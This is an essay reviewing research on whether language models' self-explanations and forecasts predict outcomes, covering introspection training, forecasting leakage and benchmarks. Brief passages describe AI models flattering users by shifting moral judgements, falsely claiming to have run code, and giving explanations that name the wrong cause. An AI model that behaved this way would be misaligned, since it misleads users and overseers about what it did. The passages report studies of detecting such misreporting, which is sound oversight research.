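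Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models. Short explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the raw reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. The choice of follow-up questions may explain the difference. If a follow-up changes one or two features of a patient, a predictor mainly needs to know which features mattered, whereas a longer trace is more likely to cover the relevant part of a passage when the follow-up can concern anything in it.

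A trace can reveal the answer to a follow-up question. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The trace already contained a note that the passage did not mention this office, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The prediction is useful, but a reader could have made it by checking the passage.

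Most of these results concern language models reading each other's explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study by the same researchers, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Even if real, it is a normalized gain of only about 5%.

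One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as a case where a plausible detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Volunteers did better when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up.

In the same study, language models acting as predictors gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model. The results for people point in the same direction as Mayne and colleagues' positive finding, but they are too weak to confirm it. People and models agreed on only about 60% of their yes-or-no predictions, so a model is a poor substitute for a human reader here.

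### Whether a model explains itself better than others can

A self-explanation might help only because it contains sensible reasons that any competent model could give. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the normalized gains, averaged over three models per family.

| Family of the tested model | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
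|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did in every model family, and the differences are statistically significant. But other models' explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain, and those explanations can't have depended on the tested model's knowledge of itself. They may still have been accurate, since models trained on similar text could easily reach the same answer for similar reasons.

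In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of factors, including low pay and a junior position. The models disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted the tested model's answer about the second employee when they read its own explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

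The researchers see the advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. A model that wrote a reasoning trace may have drawn its explanation from that trace, but the Gemma models wrote no trace and still had a small advantage.

Even that advantage need not come from examining the computation behind an answer. If GPT-5.2's parameters give a lot of weight to time at a company, they may do so both when it predicts who will leave and when it writes plausible reasons for leaving. Its explanations would then match its answers better than Claude's do, even if it had no record of how it reached a particular answer.

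### Training models to predict their own behaviour

If models have privileged access, training might teach them to use it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to produce examples for this training, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). CHIVE collects many responses from a model to each of thousands of real user requests, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then edits the request to find what makes the behaviour more or less common.

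In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which adds its second input to a random whole number smaller than its first. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma stated the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model, since the arithmetic was the same.

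The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. They showed the model its own conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

They trained two Qwen models on these questions, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits. The models also got better at recognizing when a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. But on the new edits, they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without access to the Qwen models' internal states.

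Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weak predictors did better than they would have without them, but strong ones did worse. The explanations often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

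Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions about Qwen's behaviour, and then trained both on questions about Llama's. A model with useful private information about itself should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, but neither model did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the "observer", which answers questions about what the model has done or will do. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check against the model's behaviour, then used it to detect problems such as changing a moral judgement to suit the user or claiming to have run code when it hadn't. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen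 scored 0.684 and 0.647.

That gap probably overstates the value of privileged access. A more capable outside model that read the conversations, without training on the data, scored 0.828, only about 0.08 below the observer, so the two trained outsiders were unusually weak baselines. *Introspective Oversight* also acknowledges that the observer may have learned to model Qwen's behaviour without being able to report its internal states.

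The difference in tasks doesn't obviously explain why the two studies disagree. The observer's largest improvements over other methods included detecting when the user's opinion had shifted the model's answer, which is much like detecting the influence of a hint. The observer was a larger model than the two in the CHIVE comparison, and size could matter. Running both tests on the same models would help show whether it does.

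### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

A high simulatability score doesn't prove that an explanation is right about what produced the answer. Wang's warning about systems that predict people's decisions and then attach a persuasive story applies equally to a model's explanation of its own answers.

Mills and colleagues point out that if a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a calculus textbook will help a reader predict its answers, even though the textbook contains no information about the model. They avoided this problem by using questions without objectively correct answers, but even then an explanation can improve a reader's predictions without containing information about the model.

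Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but explains that the applicant's income is too low. A tester chooses 100 similar applications. Income and postcode point to the same decision in 90 of them, because people with low incomes tend to live in the areas that the model rejects, and to opposite decisions in the other ten. A reader who follows the explanation will predict 90 answers correctly. If the reader would have got 70 right without it, the explanation has a normalized gain of 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, even though it gives the wrong cause. That is higher than any model's average in Mayne and colleagues' study.

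Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The explanation will usually help a loan broker predict which clients the model will accept. But it would mislead an applicant who plans to earn more and stay at the same address, or a regulator who wants to know whether the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

The ten applications in which income and postcode conflict would expose the error, because the reader would get them all wrong. Better evidence therefore requires follow-up questions that separate the stated cause from its likely rivals. Mayne and colleagues' pairs are realistic because they come from real records, but they separate these causes only by chance, since nobody chose them to test the reason a particular explanation gave. The CHIVE investigator chooses edits for this purpose. For example, renaming the inputs of randomNum separated the effect of the names from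 any difficulty with the arithmetic.

Wang would also require an explanation to do better than one from a storyteller who knows only the outcome. Explanations from other models nearly provide that comparison, because those models reached the same answer without access to the tested model's computation. By this standard, only the difference of about 2 to 4 points between self-explanations and other models' explanations is evidence that models describe something specific to themselves. The full gain of around 30% is evidence only that their explanations are useful.

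Even the best choice of questions would fail to reveal some errors. If Claude 3.5 Haiku always adds correctly, its mistaken claim to use the school method of carrying the one will predict every answer. To find the error, researchers need to look inside the model. They could disrupt the process that estimates the size of the result and see whether the model starts getting sums wrong. It shouldn't if it uses only the school method.

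Reading a model's activations without changing them may not be enough to predict how edits will affect its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading activations, and none improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's output identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had made a difference. The researchers use "explanation" to mean a claim about how a model behaves when its input changes, which leaves open how the model computes its answers.

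Researchers could also start with a known cause. They could train a loan model to decide by postcode, confirm on the conflicting applications that it does, and then ask it to explain its refusals. If the model cites income, they will know that the explanation is wrong, no matter how many of the other 90 answers the explanation predicts.

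## Predictions recorded before the outcome is known

A test is *prospective* if someone records the prediction before anyone, or at least the model, can know the result. For example, researchers can ask a model what a central bank will decide, and why, before the bank meets. They can't control the bank's reasons the way they can when they train a loan model to refuse applications for a known reason.

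### What an early record rules out

When researchers test a model on past events, the outcome can leak to the model through its training, background material from people who knew the outcome, or the choice of question. Each route needs its own safeguard, and Zhang and Stadie's proof means that researchers can't tell from ordinary test scores whether the safeguards worked. A test on a future event needs none of these safeguards because the outcome doesn't exist yet.

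Recording the explanation along with the forecast also stops anyone from changing the explanation later to fit the outcome. A commentator who has one explanation ready if interest rates hold and another if they rise must commit to one before the decision or admit that he has both.

None of this shows why a forecast was right. Someone who predicted a hold for all five central bank decisions in October 2026 would have been right about four, including New Zealand's surprise hold, whatever explanation they gave.

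A forecaster can score well using only the *base rate*, how often events of a certain kind happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of them can give each a 1% chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope, and has an average Brier score of 0.0099. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster scores only slightly better, at 0.0085, and looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won when 10% forecasts imply one in ten.

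A model can also forecast accurately by copying the price on a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 80 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 80%. A model that finds this price can repeat it and then explain the forecast in terms of growth or inflation, even if neither influenced it. The most informative forecasts are therefore those that differ from both the base rate and the market price and prove more accurate than either.

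### How later knowledge gets into a supposed forecast

Waiting for events can take months or years, so researchers often *backtest* instead. They have a model forecast as if from an earlier date, using only information from before that date, and score the answers immediately. Paleka and colleagues examined several published backtests and found multiple ways outcomes could leak into them.

Some researchers write their questions after the fact from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened and contain details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in a published set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set's questions are ones nobody would have asked in advance, though they call this a subjective judgement. Even weak classifiers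 could answer more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions by exploiting shortcuts in how the researchers had made them.

Questions that people asked in advance can also reveal their answers if researchers keep only the ones they can already grade. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew it was being tested in 2025 could deduce that the answer was no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then.

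A similar problem arises when an outcome becomes public long before a question's official deadline. One set of questions, all settled by January 2024, included one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another set were trivial for the same reason.

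Live forecasts can have a milder version of this problem. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction market on whether the AI company xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that it would come out just after 4 July, and the price rose to between 95% and 99%. A model that recorded a forecast on 1 July would have predicted a future event mostly by repeating his announcement.

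Restricting a web search to pages from before an event does not reliably exclude information about it, because search engines often get the dates of pages wrong and people update old pages without changing the date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January to September 2024, one result mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even when every page is correctly dated, a current search engine can reveal later events through the pages it chooses and how it ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

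Alur and colleagues estimated how common such leaks are in backtests of the AIA Forecaster, a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater. In this system, several copies of a language model search the news separately, and each makes a forecast. Another model looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches and produces a combined forecast. The researchers had a language model flag search results that revealed later events, and they checked a sample of its decisions by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results revealed such events.

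The overall leak rate of 1.65% may be an underestimate. In the hand-checked sample of 502 search records, 25 (5%) had leaks. Even among the 421 records that the checking model had passed as clean, nine (about 2%) had leaks. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate unless each record usually covered several search results.

A low leak rate per result can also affect many forecasts. If a forecaster reads 20 results and each independently has a 1.65% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835²⁰, or about 28%. Leaks probably cluster around certain questions, so they would affect fewer forecasts but those more heavily. Alur and colleagues also ran their system on markets that were still open, where no outcome could leak. The system was highly competitive with the market in what they call a modest sample.

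Paleka and colleagues recommend caution about official training cutoffs too, and point out that a model's release date is the only strict limit on what it could have learned.

Finally, a test with no leaks can still reward luck, because many outcomes may depend on a single event. Suppose each of 100 events has a 90% chance of happening if one party wins an evenly balanced election, and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every event 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first party gives every event 90%, and should score about 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin. With many competitors, some will probably have bet on the right party. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current systems gamble like this, and suggest testing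 forecasters over several separate periods.

### Forecasts of public events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known prospective comparison between AI systems and skilled people. It measures the AI systems against the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices.

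In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The one-sided p-value for its overall comparison with superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results fit the institute's claim of likely parity but don't prove equality, and the institute cautions that they don't establish that AI is ahead.

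The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

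It is harder to tell how much of the systems' success came from copying. For each market question, ForecastBench's standard prompt includes the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price. The index below is based on the Brier score, but higher is better, and always answering 50% would score 50.

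| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. A reader who saw only their score of 68.1 might have credited the models' own judgement for accuracy that came mostly from the market price.

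Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price their forecasters had seen. But that test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it would have. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system clearly beat the newer price when tested individually, and neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already named them. That is unconvincing for Cassi's system, which people had named because of its high score on the same leaderboard.

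The AIA Forecaster provides better evidence that models can add information beyond the market price. Alur and colleagues tested it on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without search and with and without the market price. They blocked the main prediction-market sites so that it couldn't find prices by searching.

| What the model had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither the price nor search | 0.116 |
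| The price, without search | 0.103 |
| Search, without the price | 0.085 |
| Both | 0.075 |
| *Market price alone* | 0.096 |

A model that searched the news without seeing the market price was more accurate than the market, so it can't have merely copied the price. However, this was a backtest on few questions. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, the market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126 (lower is better). Averaging the two forecasts was still more accurate than using the market's alone, which suggests that the AIA Forecaster's predictions reflected information that traders had missed or underrated.

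Forecasts of interest-rate decisions provide an example of copying. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it was about as accurate as the market. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who were certain of a cut in September 2025 when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast had dropped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a 90% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.01 worse than theirs, so this one decision is weak evidence that they saw something the market had missed.

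Metaculus runs a separate series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters compete with AI forecasting programs, or bots. One advantage of these comparisons is that the professionals make new forecasts each season. The table shows how the ten best bots, combined as a team, scored against the professionals, where 0 means equal accuracy.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
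|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a deficit of 20 points means that the professionals gave the actual outcome roughly 1.2 times the probability the bots gave it, and a deficit of 0.26 points means a ratio of about 1.003. The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was highly significant (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that their lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935. Equally good teams would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time.

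Either side could still have a modest advantage, since Metaculus gave a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring season. The best people remain ahead of the best single bots: professionals took the top four individual places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie holds only for the strongest systems.

Other observers broadly agree. De Neufville (2026) had thought that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but reported in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems. In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

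### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can test foresight by asking models to predict the results of experiments, such as which of ten solvents will conduct best. These questions have no market prices, and researchers can run new experiments whose results no model has seen. The studies so far cover social science, natural science and machine learning, and they vary in how well they keep the results hidden.

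Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tended to overestimate the size of the effects. A prediction that overestimates an effect can get its direction right and still mislead someone who wants to know whether the effect is big enough to matter.

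Models did much worse on a test in the natural sciences. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had experts write 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question described an experiment and asked for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short piece of text. Fifteen models got 14% to 26% right, while human experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

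The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. But the models did better on questions the experts had rated feasible, so they could often answer the more predictable questions but couldn't tell which ones those were.

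Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background first, their accuracy usually fell, so a model can evidently write science that looks relevant but makes its prediction worse.

Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search and chose papers that they say appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so by the stricter standard of release dates they could have learned some of the results. The two models' low scores suggest that any such knowledge made little difference.

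Bansal and colleagues avoided published results by running new machine-learning experiments. They used eight old competitions from the website Kaggle, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Language models proposed 288 changes to existing programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Excluding failures left 269 results. Five models predicted each new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change.

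The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. To measure more than direction, the researchers calculated *R*², the share of the variation in actual changes that a straight-line fit to the predicted changes explains. It is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the results and 1 if they line up perfectly. Opus 5.5 reached 0.49 and Kimi K3 0.13. Under a simple statistical model, the change a predictor ranks highest yields on average √*R*² of the gain from the best change available, so Opus 5.5's top-ranked change should yield about 70% of that gain. The study did not include human forecasters for comparison.

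All five models underestimated large changes, the opposite of the error in social science. Their accuracy also varied greatly between competitions. For Opus 5.5, *R*² was 0.94 for classifying abusive comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights as a change that should hurt performance. Opus 5.5 also predicted a clear decline, but the score improved substantially.

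The experiments were new, so no model could have learned their results in training, but people have discussed the competitions publicly for years. One task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, and one proposed change was to tell the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't show whether the model inferred that a named giver implies a successful request or learned this from a discussion in its training data.

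*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. An agent reads a description of the experiments and ranks them by expected result, for example ranking 13 chemical additives by the yield it expects from each. It has up to eight hours and can search the web and run calculations. The measured results stay in a separate computing environment until the agent has committed to a ranking.

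The score is the correlation between the agent's ranks and the measured ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for random guesses. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of experiments and *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual rank. An agent that ranks four solvents correctly except for swapping the top two has differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and scores 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

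Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the public tasks, at 0.478, but that average covers only 44 of the 100 because its developer's safety filter for biological risks blocked most of the rest. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. The weakest of the 13 setups averaged 0.227. All were better than chance, but even the best beat the threshold for a statistically significant ranking on only about half of the tasks. There was no human baseline. The absolute scores also depend on the choice of tasks, because the researchers selected most of them partly for difficulty, judged mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did in a trial.

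The public tasks come from papers that appeared between January 2025 and August 2026, so the results could have reached an agent through training or the web. To prevent this, the researchers removed identifying details, monitored searches and told agents to stop if they came across the source. Agents that encountered identifying information had no detectable advantage. Another 16 private tasks came from unpublished experiments, and these are much stronger evidence that the agents could predict results. Eleven setups completed at least nine of the private tasks. Their averages ranged from 0.206 to 0.405, all significantly better than random ranking.

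Two of the private tasks concerned the same kind of electrolyte, a lithium salt in different solvents. When the agents ranked the solutions by how well they conducted electricity, all 13 setups scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked solutions by the range of voltages they could withstand, the 12 setups with scores were between −0.55 and 0.07. The agents clearly knew something about conductivity, but their success on that task was not proof of a general understanding of electrolytes, since they did so much worse on voltage.

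Tu and colleagues found that the agents' rankings agreed with one another (average correlation 0.52) much more than with the measurements (0.33). The agents seem to have shared rules of thumb, such as assuming that a result steadily rises or falls with some property of the material. Their elaborate simulations often calculated a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the result. Giving GPT-6 Astra much more time to reason did not improve its score.

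### From forecasting skill to explanation

These results show that language models can predict some outcomes before learning them. A model with only hindsight could not rank unpublished experiments better than chance or match professional forecasters on future events. The models have information that makes some outcomes more probable than others, which predictive explanations need.

But the forecasts are not evidence that the accompanying explanations contain that information. In many forecasting systems, the final number doesn't come from a single line of reasoning. After the AIA Forecaster combines its separate forecasts, it uses a formula called Platt scaling to push the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. One simple version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 2 squares the odds, so a forecast of 60%, with odds of 1.5, becomes 69%,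 with odds of 2.25. The adjustment may well make the forecasts more accurate on average, but the extra nine percentage points are not based on any additional fact about the event.

A forecast can also rely on a good predictor that doesn't explain the outcome. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a market price of 92% for a rate cut predicts the cut without explaining why the Federal Reserve would make it. The system in the Financial Times test at least cited the market trackers it relied on. If it had written about the labour market instead, its forecast would have been just as accurate, but readers would have attributed that accuracy to the wrong evidence.

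A prospective test can reveal more if it records *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an event if something else happens first. Suppose a market puts the chance of an interest-rate hold at 80%, and a model also predicts 80%, citing soft growth. New growth figures are due before the meeting and have an 80% chance of being weak. If growth really drives the model's forecast, the model might give a 90% chance of a hold after weak figures and 40% after strong ones. These average to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%, so the overall forecast looks the same as a copied price. But the conditional forecasts specify how much the chance of a hold depends on growth, which anyone can check over many meetings.

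Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that remain in question for AI systems, so their record on ordinary questions doesn't establish that they can do it. Even a model that makes accurate conditional forecasts could give the wrong cause, as in the loan example, because growth and inflation often push a central bank towards the same decision. The most useful meetings for such a test would be those held when growth is weak and inflation is high.

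## Whether a convincing explanation signals a good prediction

Checking a model's conditional forecasts against events takes many central bank meetings. Someone reading a single explanation must judge from the text alone whether it would have pointed to the right outcome beforehand.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, assess whether a convincing explanation signals a good prediction using a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sound claim looks convincing divided by the chance that an unsound one does. Suppose that 90% of explanations that would have predicted an outcome look convincing, and only 10% of those that wouldn't have do. The ratio is 9, so a reader who starts at even odds should be 90% confident in a convincing explanation. If language models raise that 10% to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to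 53%. Polishing the text doesn't help, because it adds no information about the event. Asking a model to grade its own output doesn't help either, unless it can check that output against something independent.

### Sixty markers of good reasoning

Forecasting tournaments are useful for studying the connection between explanations and accuracy because people write the explanations before anyone knows the outcome. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. On 20 December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster wrote that time was running out and that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, which North Korea's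 leader had shown no willingness to do.

GPT-4o scored 55,463 such explanations from 0 to 2 on each of 60 patterns, which the researchers call *explanation quality markers*. They expected some patterns, such as using past cases to work out a base rate, to accompany accurate forecasts, and others, such as oversimplifying, looking only for confirming evidence, or saying that something "will" happen, to accompany inaccurate ones. They then combined the scores into one number, using weights fitted to the accuracy of other forecasts.

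The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with the Brier score of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question. They also measured each forecaster's accuracy over a whole season. The table shows how strongly several indicators correlated with accuracy in the paper's four studies.

| Study | Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
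| Main test | Markers | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| | Older text-analysis methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Following season | Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| | Forecaster's past accuracy | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Explanations that people rated | Markers | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| New forecasts from 2025 | Markers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| | Human ratings | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If both measures followed bell curves, the forecast with the better-scoring explanation would be the more accurate of two about 56% of the time. Chance limits how well any indicator can do, because even a well-founded 10% forecast looks bad the one time in ten that the event happens. Averaging over a season removes much of that noise. With a correlation of 0.51, the forecaster with the better-scoring explanations would be the more accurate of two about 67% of the time.

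Marker scores identified weak forecasts much better than they identified the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A poor explanation is therefore a useful warning of a weak forecast, but an excellent explanation is only slightly stronger evidence of accuracy than a decent one.

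GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of many of the 2011–2015 questions, which could have influenced its scores. The data could not have included the outcomes of the 2025 questions, which resolved after the training cutoff, and the correlation for single forecasts was only slightly lower for those questions. GPT-4o was also given each forecast's probability along with the explanation, and some of the most useful markers depend on that probability, including whether the forecast and explanation agree. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the forecast itself rather than from the explanation.

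### What human raters reward

The raters' correlation of 0.07 isn't strictly comparable with the markers' 0.23, because raters in the original tournament did not see the probabilities and were judging usefulness, whereas the researchers had fitted the marker weights to accuracy. Raters tended to prefer longer explanations, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy (the square root of an explanation's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its average rating and −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy). They also gave too much weight to factual detail and mostly overlooked extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once the researchers allowed for the other patterns.

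These raters were forecasters who had already answered the same questions, and they used a checklist refined over four seasons. Even so, the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33. People did better in the 2025 study, where their ratings of single forecasts were slightly more informative than the markers. Length correlated most strongly with those ratings, ahead of factual detail.

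Forecasters wrote all these explanations before the outcome, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell a predictive explanation from one written with hindsight. It also measures whether good explanations accompany good forecasts, not whether they would improve a reader's forecast. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster may reach a number one way and justify it another way.

### Right answers with poor reasoning

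*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores a forecast's reasoning separately from its answer. An AI agent is given a question that has already resolved, but it can search only articles published before a cutoff date that precedes the outcome. The agent submits an answer with a probability and, in some settings, a graph of the events predicted to cause the outcome.

The reasoning counts as valid only if the agent uses relevant evidence that was available at the time and identifies events that mattered. After the question resolves, another AI system collects articles about what happened and builds its own graph of causes. *Source precision* is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in this later collection. *Key-event recall* is the share of the five most important events in the later graph that also appear in the agent's graph, with similar wording and dates no more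 than seven days apart.

The researchers tested six models on up to 120 questions each, excluding questions that had opened before a model's training cutoff. This left 525 forecasts in each setting.

| Setting | Answer | Forecasts | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | Right | 297 | 5.1% | – |
| | Wrong | 228 | 4.7% | – |
| Search, no graph | Right | 361 | – | 63.7% |
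| | Wrong | 164 | – | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Right | 338 | 10.8% | 62.6% |
| | Wrong | 187 | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The paper reports averages, not how many right forecasts had poor reasoning, but the averages imply a minimum. With search and a graph, the right forecasts recovered an average of 10.8% of five events, or 0.54 events each. Because a forecast can't recover part of an event, at least 46% of the right forecasts recovered none. Wrong forecasts also often had good evidence, and nearly half of the sources behind them were relevant. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the wrong forecasts had slightly better sources than the right ones.

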